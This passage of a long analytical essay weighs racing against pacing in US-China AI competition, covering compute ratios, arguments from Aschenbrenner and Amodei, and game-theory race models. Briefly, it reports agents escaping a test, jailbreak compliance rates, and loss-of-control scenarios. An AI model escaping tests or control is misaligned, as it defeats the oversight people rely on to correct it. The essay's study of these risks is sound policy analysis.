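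A year is longer than any current estimate of the American lead in models, so the United States would fall behind if China kept its pace. Larsen and Dean don't think a year would be enough for safety, and want governments to use the year to put a more lasting policy in place.

### Forethought's compute argument

Parrack's case for pacing rests on the American advantage in compute. Let China's total be 1 unit and the American total 9.

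Parrack first compares individual companies. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. This is less than the national ratio, presumably because more large companies share the American total. Extra compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but some experiments must wait for the results of others. Parrack therefore estimates that the 3.5-fold advantage makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, assuming both sides' models are equally good at research. That is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, doubling a laboratory's compute speeds up its research by about 40%.

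If the American laboratory gave up this extra speed, it would need 1/3.5, or 29%, of its present research compute to match its counterpart. Larsen and Dean's example happens to involve a cut of almost the same size, from 64% to 19%, which leaves about 30% of the original amount. On Parrack's numbers, a laboratory that followed their example would still do research about as fast as its Chinese rival. Alternatively, it could use twice as much compute as the rival and extend its lead slowly.

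The national calculation concerns what is left over. If China put half its compute into research, it would have 0.5 units for everything else. The United States could match that research with 0.5 units and keep 8.5, which is 17 times as much. Parrack concludes that even with models of equal quality, the United States could run far more AI workers in its economy and armed forces, and several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. The result does not depend much on the exact ratio, unless the ratio collapses:

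| American compute (China = 1) | Left after matching 0.5 units of research | Multiple of China's remaining 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9, the figure Parrack uses | 8.5 | 17 |
| 7.2, from the shares since 2022 that 何 reports | 6.7 | 13 |
| 2, if China could buy American chips directly, in a projection that Astral Codex Ten cites | 1.5 | 3 |

The arithmetic is correct, but a surplus of chips is less useful than it seems. Private companies would own most of the 8.5 units and need them to serve customers, so a government that wanted AI defenders would have to buy or requisition the capacity. An attacker also needs to find only one flaw among all the systems that defenders have to protect.

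The claim about research speed fits the record poorly so far. A country whose laboratories worked 1.9 times as fast would extend its lead by almost a month every month. But between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's lag behind the frontier at release fell from 95 days to 64. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI does more of the research, so the effect may appear later. Copying may also be so much easier than discovering that the follower gets most of the leader's extra speed without extra effort.

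### Three ways the argument could fail

Parrack considers three objections. The first is that China might pool its compute when the United States can't, because American companies are rivals and competition law makes it hard for them to combine. How much this matters depends on how concentrated Chinese compute already is. The leading American laboratory has 3.5 times as much compute as the largest Chinese developer, so a project that pooled all of China's compute would overtake it if that developer holds less than 29% of the Chinese total. If the developer holds 15%, the pooled project would have 1.9 times the American laboratory's compute and, on the square-root rule, do research nearly 40% faster.

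The possibility that Beijing could pool China's chips is a serious gap in the case for pacing, although pooling would be difficult and disruptive. The chips are of different makes and in different places, and many of them serve the factories and public services that Chinese policymakers care about most. The United States would still have nine times as much compute in total, but it would need a legal way to combine two or three companies' chips at short notice. It could prepare this before slowing down.

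Export controls might also fail during a slowdown. If they did, leading American companies would lose their advantage in compute before the country as a whole did. If American compute stayed as divided among companies as it is now, a leading laboratory would have no advantage over its Chinese counterpart once the national ratio fell to about 2.6 to one. At two to one it would be behind, and could no longer slow down without losing ground. In 2026, however, the ratio was rising. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker, to be still catching up in 2027 and 2028. A slowdown of several months therefore carries much less of this risk than one of several years.

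The last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident, for instance by misjudging a Chinese model that no outsider had seen. Chips give some protection, since a country that has slowed down still owns them and can return them to research. At 1.9 times China's speed, an American laboratory that was three months behind would catch up in a little over three months. But Parrack's figure of 1.9 applies only when both sides' models are equally capable. If China had pulled ahead, its models would be better at research, and the United States would lose some or all of its advantage in speed. Chips therefore protect against a small lapse that someone notices early, but they may help very little if AI research is already largely automated.

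Theft could erase the American lead even if American labs never slow down. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights or copy the methods behind it overnight, and cites a 2024 RAND study to show that labs are not on course to withstand a state's spies. This is a good reason to spend the first months of any slowdown on security, so that the remaining lead is harder to steal.

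### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In its paper, Anthropic proposes making the American lead larger. By 2028 it expects "transformative" AI, which it pictures as a country of geniuses in a data centre, and it describes two scenarios for the competition at that point.

In the scenario it hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American laboratory makes a large advance in 2028, China gets similar abilities only in 2029 or 2030. By then, Washington has stopped chip smuggling, closed off foreign data centres to Chinese developers, tightened controls on chip-making equipment, helped laboratories block distillation, and promoted American AI abroad.

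In the other scenario, those loopholes stay open and China is only a few months behind. China has adopted AI in its economy and security services faster than the United States has, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres across much of the world. Anthropic fears that such a close race would push companies to release models without proper tests and make governments reluctant to regulate them.

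Anthropic's paper says that a 12 to 24 month lead "may be possible", without calculating how to reach it. As a rough check, a nine-to-one advantage in compute is equivalent to a lead of about 22 to 29 months, so a 24-month lead would require nearly all of that advantage to translate into better models. At present only a fraction does. Anthropic attributes this to illicit compute and distillation. If it is right, stopping them should lengthen the lead a great deal. If Chan is right that Chinese laboratories also owe their position to their own innovations, stopping them would lengthen the lead by less, and 12 months looks more plausible than 24.

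Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping chips and its own models away from Chinese competitors. That is a reason to want the missing calculation, though not an argument against the policy.

A longer lead would be useful for safety. By the formula above, a 12-month lead with a two-month reserve would allow a complete stop of ten months. Anthropic's paper instead proposes that democracies use the time to set rules for AI, and predicts that China would negotiate more seriously over safety with a rival that is far ahead. In the paper's favourable scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, so nobody has used it to slow down.

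### Why the months may go unspent

A government that wanted to use part of the American lead to pause AI development would have to choose an estimate of the lead's size. If it assumed nine months and paused for seven, but the lead was really three, it would end up four months behind. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls the usual definition of the gap "treacherous" because it hides distinctions that matter. A cautious official would plan for the lowest credible estimate. If that were three months and the official kept two in reserve, one month would be left for a pause.

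The lead is also a national one, but individual companies decide whether to slow down. In October 박 reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was fourth on Artificial Analysis' main index, three points behind the best American model, so the models ranked above it were even closer to one another. If the United States were six months ahead of China, but its leading company were only one month ahead of the next American one, that company would lose first place after pausing for a month, although the country could pause for much longer and still be ahead. One company's pause would hardly reduce the national lead, because its American rivals would keep advancing. The pause would give that company time to fix its own systems, but it wouldn't fix any problems in its rivals' systems.

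A laboratory with a lead does not have to use the extra time for safety. If it is six months ahead, it can start a larger training run, and its investors may expect it to. Larsen and Dean want companies to disclose how they divide their compute and independent auditors to verify the figures, which would at least let outsiders see how a company was using its lead. In their example, a laboratory moves compute out of capability research. About 70% of that compute goes to serving customers, and the share of the laboratory's total compute used for research that does not aim at more capable models, which includes safety research, rises from 4% to 11%.

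## The argument for racing, premise by premise

Advocates of racing want a country that is six months ahead to use those months to get further ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define racing more narrowly than everyday speech does. In their sense, a country races if the wish to reach AGI before anyone else is the main thing driving its decisions about AI. It then refuses to slow itself down and tries to slow its rivals. A country can try to stay ahead without racing in this sense. The case for racing needs five premises:

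1. Whoever builds the most advanced AI first gains a large and lasting advantage.
2. A Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one.
3. China will race whatever the United States does.
4. American speed changes who wins.
5. The winner can control what it builds and keep what it wins.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the argument in June 2024, in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Chhabra (2025) urged the Senate in December to keep the American lead as large as possible. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a 2026 strategy paper from American Global Strategies, calls the race "America's to lose" and recommends winning it through innovation and worldwide adoption.

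Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts much of the argument but rejects its conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks AI companies to improve their models more slowly, delaying progress by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, replies that slowing down would be self-sabotage.

### What the first builder would gain

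Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and to produce a century of progress in military technology in less than ten years. In Situational Awareness, he compares the resulting military advantage to the American-led coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had about as many troops and tanks as the coalition, but its technology was 20 to 30 years behind. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI were improving itself very quickly.

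A short calculation shows how much this depends on the speed of progress. If technology advances k times as fast as usual, a lead of L years is worth

k × L years of ordinary progress

If a century of progress happens in a decade, k is 10, and a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of progress at the usual rate, the same gap as in the Gulf War. But estimates of the American lead in 2026 ran from about three to nine months, which would equal only 2.5 to 7.5 years. For a three-month lead to equal 20 years, technology would have to advance 80 times as fast as usual. The leader would also have to turn its inventions into working weapons within those three months.

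Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to allow "complete world domination", so its holder would have to neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines, that tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart such methods even if a superintelligence designed them. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks, which makes them hard to disable by hacking.

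Advocates often skip the steps between a better model and greater power. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks what it would be leading in. He asks whether an advantage serves attack or defence, works in practice or only on a benchmark, and affects one sector or the whole economy and military. He also asks whether it can defeat the other side's countermeasures, be deployed at scale and outlast the next model release. A country whose model scores well on benchmarks still has to find the minerals and build the factory to make drones, and train the unit that flies them.

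Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without help, is a good case for these questions. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026, and it helped Mozilla fix more Firefox security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic warns that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to penetrate critical American infrastructure. The advantage was real, served both attack and defence, and needed no new factories. But it was mostly limited to software and would last only until rivals had similar models. The lead was worth having because an attacker can do a great deal of damage in a few months, but it was nowhere near large enough to dominate the world.

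A country that can defeat an army may still fail to impose its will. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, points to American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, all against much weaker opponents. Iraq supports both sides of the argument, because superior technology defeated its army in 1991 but a later war did not give the United States the political outcome it wanted.

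The best reply is that recursive self-improvement could open a wider gap between rivals than any in history. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a very large gap might be decisive, but they doubt that any single step would be, because an AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not those at level 29. The first builder would probably gain a large advantage, at least for a time, but the advantage would last only if its AI improved too suddenly for rivals to follow or interfere.

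### Whose lead would be worse

The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer, says the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not. The strongest evidence for this view is how the Chinese government already uses AI in Xinjiang, where its security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress minorities. Authoritarian rulers have always been limited by their need for people to watch and punish others, and Anthropic fears that powerful AI will remove this limit. Aschenbrenner imagines a dictatorship that could last forever because its millions of robotic police officers would never join a coup. He admits he does not know what the Chinese leadership intends.

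One objection is that an AI nobody controls would be equally bad whoever had built it. Suppose each side has the same probability r of losing control. The builder's nationality then matters only in the cases where control holds. If H is the additional harm that a Chinese victory would do in those cases, the additional harm to expect is

(1 − r) × H

At a 10% risk of losing control, the difference between the two countries keeps 90% of its importance, and at 50% it keeps half. The objection therefore makes it less important which country wins, but the winner stops mattering only if loss of control is almost certain.

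The two sides may also run different risks. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic's paper reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When testers at the American government's AI institute used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

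These figures support the claim that American models are harder to misuse. They are weaker evidence about loss of control, since a model that refuses to help criminals may still escape from a test, as OpenAI's agents did. The Chinese Communist Party is determined to keep power, so it also has a strong reason to stop an AI it could not control, though its officials may be afraid to report bad news.

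An American lead is also safer only while American developers are more careful than Chinese ones. If a careful American company runs a 10% risk of losing control of its AI and a Chinese company runs a 20% risk, an American lead halves the danger. If the American company rushes until its own risk is 20%, that benefit is gone and only the political difference between the two countries remains. Chinese carelessness is therefore a good reason to want an American lead, but it does little to justify cutting safety work to get one.

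An American victory is not automatically a victory for democracy. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei objects to both domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and that his main concern about autonomous weapons and strategic decisions made by AI is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". An American lead still looks preferable to a Chinese one, as long as American institutions continue to restrain the people who hold it.

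### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner advised Americans to assume an all-out Chinese effort, but he did not claim that China was already racing. He wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI. Other advocates often treat the assumption as a fact. Mateusz notes the common claim that China would race whatever the US did, which makes diplomacy look pointless. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in a critique that Mateusz cites, says the commission's report gave no evidence that Beijing wanted AGI in order to gain a decisive advantage.

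China is certainly competing in AI. Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars that the Chinese government has put into AI and chips, and to Chinese military strategists who hope AI will help their forces overtake America's. The Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. None of this shows that China is racing to build superintelligence, since a government that only wanted better factories and weapons would do the same.

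Like Chan, Mateusz found that the Party seemed to care mostly about specific applications. Rendall and colleagues don't see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China talks or behaves in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of this race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

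Some of this evidence is getting weaker. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race was under way, partly because many leading models had open weights. Open release may now be becoming less common in China. A secret government project would also not appear in public speeches, but Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that it would be hard to hide for long, because data centres, electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements would reveal it.

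Moonshot and DeepSeek want customers, so they will keep improving their models whether or not Beijing wants superintelligence. Their progress alone limits how far the United States can slow down without losing its lead, but it does not show that the Chinese government would start a crash programme regardless of what Washington did.

American behaviour may influence whether China races. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive investment looks to the other like preparation for attack, so the other invests more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think China is substantially less likely to race if the United States does not. An advocate of racing can answer that China's leaders may change their minds whatever Washington does, and that a slower United States would by then have lost time. This is a reason to watch for a Chinese programme and be ready to speed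 up, but racing before there is any sign of one could prompt China to start it.

### What American speed changes

Speed matters only if the contest is close. Aschenbrenner expected it to become close because China could outbuild the United States and steal its methods. Chinese factories could already make chips that he estimated were two to three times worse per dollar than Nvidia's. He thought electricity and industrial capacity, rather than chips, would limit the largest data centres, and in ten years China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

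The first half of this forecast has not come true so far. The United States still had at least seven times as much AI compute as China in 2026, and its share was growing. Aschenbrenner was looking several years ahead, so China could still catch up. Despite the compute gap, Chinese models remained only months behind American ones, so his second route, getting hold of American methods, deserves more attention.

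Chinese developers can learn from published papers, from employees who change jobs and from American models themselves. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's evidence that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models, for use in distillation. Suppose American companies hurry and reach some level of AI G months sooner, and Chinese companies capture a share s of that gain. The American lead then grows by

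(1 − s) × G months

If three-quarters of a four-month gain leaks to China, the lead grows by one month. The more advanced AI still arrives four months sooner, so safety researchers have four months less to prepare for it. Likewise, a four-month delay would shorten the lead by only one month, though nobody knows what share of a gain actually leaks.

Theft could erase the benefit of speed, and Aschenbrenner describes a worse possibility in Situational Awareness. If China stole a model that could do AI research and took less care than the United States, it might move through the next stage faster. By his own argument, then, better security has to come before speed.

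Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, because they depend on factories, capital and skills that are hard to copy. The American lead in compute is of this kind, and Anthropic expects it to matter more as AI systems do more of the research. If so, American speed will matter more than it has so far. But a country can keep its lead in compute without running every laboratory at full speed.

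Leavy thinks a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the open-weight model on which everyone else builds. He believes Amodei's plan threatens both. It would threaten the second by requiring every model to have an owner who can withdraw it. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months, so the worry about open models is reasonable. But an American company could compete with Qwen by publishing a good existing model, without building the next frontier model any sooner.

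### Could the winner control what it builds?

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence is dangerous and that a lead is the best protection. A country two years ahead could use part of its lead to make sure it can trust its systems, for example by stopping for six months. A country only two months ahead would have no margin. Once American victory was certain, the United States would offer to leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits if China accepted limits on dangerous technology. He calls the hope for an earlier safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it.

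Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions behind this plan: that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous. A country would have to avoid or survive a war, keep control of the AI and preserve its own political system.

The larger the advantage from winning the race, the greater the danger of war. If China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, it might attack data centres or chip factories first, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles in the hope of avoiding a nuclear reply. The danger would be avoided if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be little reason to race. The United States could try to hide the project, but that would be very difficult. China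 might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and leave no time for caution. The United States gains little if China can steal the results, but preventing theft gives China more reason to attack.

An advocate of racing could answer that the United States should finish before China understands the danger. But a project large enough to succeed would be hard to hide, and its supporters would have to explain its purpose to Congress in public.

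Rendall and colleagues take the risk of war seriously but are less sure that China would strike. Political leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy a rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Still, a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if it could see the rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics that Beijing could act against the island if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

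Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI would give one country a decisive advantage, loss of control is also more likely and would be worse. An AI that could defeat every army would be a deadly threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. For one country to get that far ahead before others could react, AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, and methods that controlled one generation might then fail on the next before anyone had time to develop new ones.

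Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how racing would undermine safety research. If racing made AI develop twice as fast, each generation of models would be the best available for half as long, so researchers would have half the time to study it and use it in their work before a more dangerous one arrived. Tests would also lose much of their value, because discovering that a model is unsafe does little good if competition makes it impossible to hold the model back.

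Advocates reply that researchers need advanced models to learn how to make such models safe, so slower development would slow safety research as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this may be true of technical work. But they identify at least four other ways in which AI could lead to catastrophe: deliberate misuse by whoever controls it, a preventive war, a series of shocks that together break down society, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Addressing these risks requires laws, treaties and institutions, and faster AI development does little to help governments put them in place sooner.

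Even an AI that obeyed perfectly could endanger the democracy that built it. The company, project leader or officials controlling it would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals, so a coup would be much more likely to succeed. Congress and the public would also have little chance to set limits on a project run quickly and in secret. Katzke and Futerman therefore doubt that an American victory would preserve the liberal democracy the race was meant to defend.

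Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government might still decide to race. It sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence will escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. The other dangers can reverse this decision. Suppose that, besides the 10% risk of losing control, the project carries a 5% risk of war and a 10% risk that a small group seizes power at home. The chance of avoiding all three is

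0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 77%

The risk of disaster is then 23%, compared with 20% from waiting. The two added figures are invented, and slightly lower ones would again favour building. The 20% could also fall if American restraint made a Chinese project less likely. A decision to race depends on small differences between probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

Rendall and colleagues group the dangers differently. A country that starts a race may be overtaken, may provoke a war and may lose control of what it builds. Advocates of racing, who usually assume that the country they are advising will win, give less attention to the danger of being overtaken. Rendall and colleagues also find Aschenbrenner's plan for the period after victory unclear. It requires China not to attack beforehand, and then either to accept American terms or to be defeated with acceptable losses. It also requires an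 American government that cares about safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

The winner would also have difficulty keeping its advantage. Arbel and Tokson argue that it could make its victory permanent only by conquering the loser, destroying the loser's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Aschenbrenner would rather offer China a deal in exchange for its cooperation. This is more humane, but he doesn't explain why China should trust a country that could break the deal at will.

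Aschenbrenner's own figures also count against his plan. He wanted a lead of about two years, but in 2026 it was closer to the two months he thought would leave no margin. He could answer that this shows how urgently the lead must grow. Until it does, though, the winner cannot count on having time to make its AI safe.

### Staying ahead without maximum speed

The full argument needs all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 33%. That alone does not refute the argument, because a one-in-three chance of foreign domination would justify a great deal of effort. Which premise is false matters more, because the United States would have different reasons to act in each case.

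| If this is false | What the United States still has reason to do |
|---|---|
| The first builder gains a large and lasting advantage | Compete in AI as in other important industries, and prepare for temporary threats such as new hacking tools |
| A Chinese lead would be much worse | Avoid dependence on any foreign power, but not take large risks to finish first |
| China will race whatever happens | Keep pace with Chinese companies, watch for a state programme and avoid provoking one |
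| American speed changes who wins | Protect models and chips, and use the time for safety |
| The winner can control AI and keep its gains | Keep enough strength to deter an attack, and slow the most dangerous work |

The last failure weakens the case for maximum speed the most. If the winner can't control its AI, a larger advantage from AI also means greater danger to the winner, so the first premise no longer supports racing, even if it is true.

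The argument for staying ahead of China needs much weaker premises than the argument for racing. It requires only that a Chinese lead would be somewhat worse than an American one and that Chinese companies will keep improving. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a general technological advantage over China, which most American politicians want, from a race to superintelligence. Bauschard supports competing in drones, cyber defence and industry, but asks advocates of further acceleration to explain what it would achieve. A country can compete in these areas while testing its models properly and holding some of them back.

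Racing at maximum speed needs a stronger justification, because each additional month of lead must be worth the added danger. This is harder to show once a country is clearly ahead, since the first months of lead protect it from being overtaken and later months add less protection. Advocates can fairly reply that nobody knows exactly how large the lead is. That is a reason to keep some extra lead in reserve, but it doesn't justify unlimited speed, because the risk of losing control of AI is also uncertain.

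Aschenbrenner and Amodei disagree less than the labels "racing" and "pacing" suggest. Both want democracies to be ahead, and both would give up some of the lead for safety. Aschenbrenner would wait to do so until the critical months of the transition to superintelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 and that companies should begin slowing now.

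Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, but each government may still believe that the other will race whatever happens.

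## Models in which each side chooses once

A government that expects its rival to race whatever happens has little reason to hold back. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when a rational rival would race regardless. In the simplest models, two countries each choose once, at the same time, without knowing the other's choice.

### Three games from the same two moves

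Suppose the United States and China can each race or restrain themselves. If both restrain, nothing changes and each gets 0. Winning is worth 10, losing costs L, and a catastrophe costs each country C. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if one country races and 20% if both do. A country that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, and two racing countries have equal chances. On average, each country then gets:

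- 9 − 0.1C if it races alone
- −0.9L − 0.1C if it restrains itself while the other races
- 4 − 0.4L − 0.2C if both race

The probabilities are only examples. L and C are the quantities that advocates of racing and of restraint disagree about most. If L is 20 and C is 50, the game is a prisoner's dilemma (the American payoff comes first in each cell):

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
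| US restrains | 0, 0 | −23, 4 |
| US races | 4, −23 | −14, −14 |

Racing is better for the United States whatever China does, because it gets 4 rather than 0 if China does not race and −14 rather than −23 if China does. The same is true for China, so both race and get −14, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither raced.

If the catastrophe is twice as bad (C = 100), the game becomes a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

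| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 0, 0 | −28, −1 |
| US races | −1, −28 | −24, −24 |

Now neither country wants to race if the other holds back, but each still prefers to race if the other does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Katzke and Futerman call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma" for this reason. Compared with racing, a country that restrains itself gains 1 if its rival does too and loses 4 if its rival races, so it should be at least 80% sure that its rival will hold back. If C were 130, it would need to be only 20% sure.

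Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed toward each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. It appears if C is 50 again but losing does no harm in itself, so that L is 0:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 0, 0 | −5, 4 |
| US races | 4, −5 | −6, −6 |

In a game of Chicken, each country wants to race if the other gives way, and to give way if the other races. Each is therefore tempted to commit to racing early and visibly, so that its rival has to give way. The model applies only if a second racing project would add a lot of danger and defeat would be bearable. Few officials in Washington or Beijing would agree that defeat is bearable.

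With these probabilities, a country does better by racing against a restrained rival if C is below 90, and against a racing rival if C is below 40 + 5L. If C is above both limits, each country restrains itself whatever the other does. If C is below 20 − 2L, both countries prefer a race to mutual restraint, a situation game theorists call deadlock. For this to happen, the catastrophe must be mild and losing must be less bad than winning is good (L below 10). *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), an essay in the Yale Review of International Studies, gives an example in which each country puts the chance of building beneficial AI at 70% alone and 75% under a joint regime. Cooperation adds so little safety that neither country wants to share the benefits.

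### How bad the catastrophe has to be

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher works out where the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens. If winning is worth W and losing control costs D, the game is a stag hunt once the probability of losing control exceeds

W / (W + D)

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post replies to Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who argued that mutual deterrence could not work unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%". By this formula, the threshold is 50% only for someone who thinks losing control is just as bad as winning is good.

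Ash also argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that has been cheated cannot retaliate. The formula does not account for this problem. In a stag hunt neither side wants to cheat, but each has to know that the other sees the risk the same way. If Washington puts the danger at 15% and Beijing puts it at 5%, and both think doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, Beijing still gains by racing. One reader of the post also pointed out that superintelligence might save a leader from dying of old age, which would raise W.

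Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, found a similar boundary with a different meaning of restraint. In their model, exactly one country builds AGI even if neither hurries. The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to its normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, and acceleration by either country costs both of them c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

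(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and a coordination game, with the structure of a stag hunt, if c is larger. If being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40 and x is 30%, the boundary is at c = 12.

In the RAND model, the fear of losing can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because a careful rival may still finish first. In the philosophy teacher's model it cannot, because a country whose rival has stopped has nobody to lose to. An agreement to stop building superintelligence would therefore be less vulnerable to this fear than an agreement to keep building it carefully, although stopping is the more drastic step.

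### Racing to the precipice

Countries and companies can also choose how careful to be, rather than simply whether to race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that much later work starts from. Each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is

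capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

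Take two bitter rivals, so that e is 1, and let μ be 2. Suppose neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But its AI also becomes more dangerous, which matters in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

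s = μ / (e × n)

with a maximum of 1. Here s is 2 / (1 × 2) = 1, so both teams take every precaution and there is no risk.

If each team learns its own capability, a weak team knows that it needs to cut corners. In this case a team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, and the average risk of disaster is 33%. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead takes precautions that work 30% of the time, and the average risk rises to 42%. The same formulas give the other rows of this table, all with μ at 2:

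| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. If μ is 10, for example, going from two bitter rivals to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to need to cut corners.

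The public case is the closest to the 2026 contest, where anyone can look up how AI models score. The leader uses its lead to make its AI safer, and a given lead allows more safety against a less hostile rival. For example, a lead of 0.3 makes the AI 60% safe when enmity is 0.5. But the leader in the model knows exactly how far ahead it is, while estimates of the American lead differ by a factor of three.

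Information is not always harmful, however. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but have more reason to cut corners when they discover a narrow one. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely.

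*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reached nearly the opposite result about the number of rivals. In its model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the player stronger, but if any player passes an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A player that is more careful than the most careless one loses strength without making anyone safer. All players therefore end up equally careless, at a level determined by the player that values victory most.

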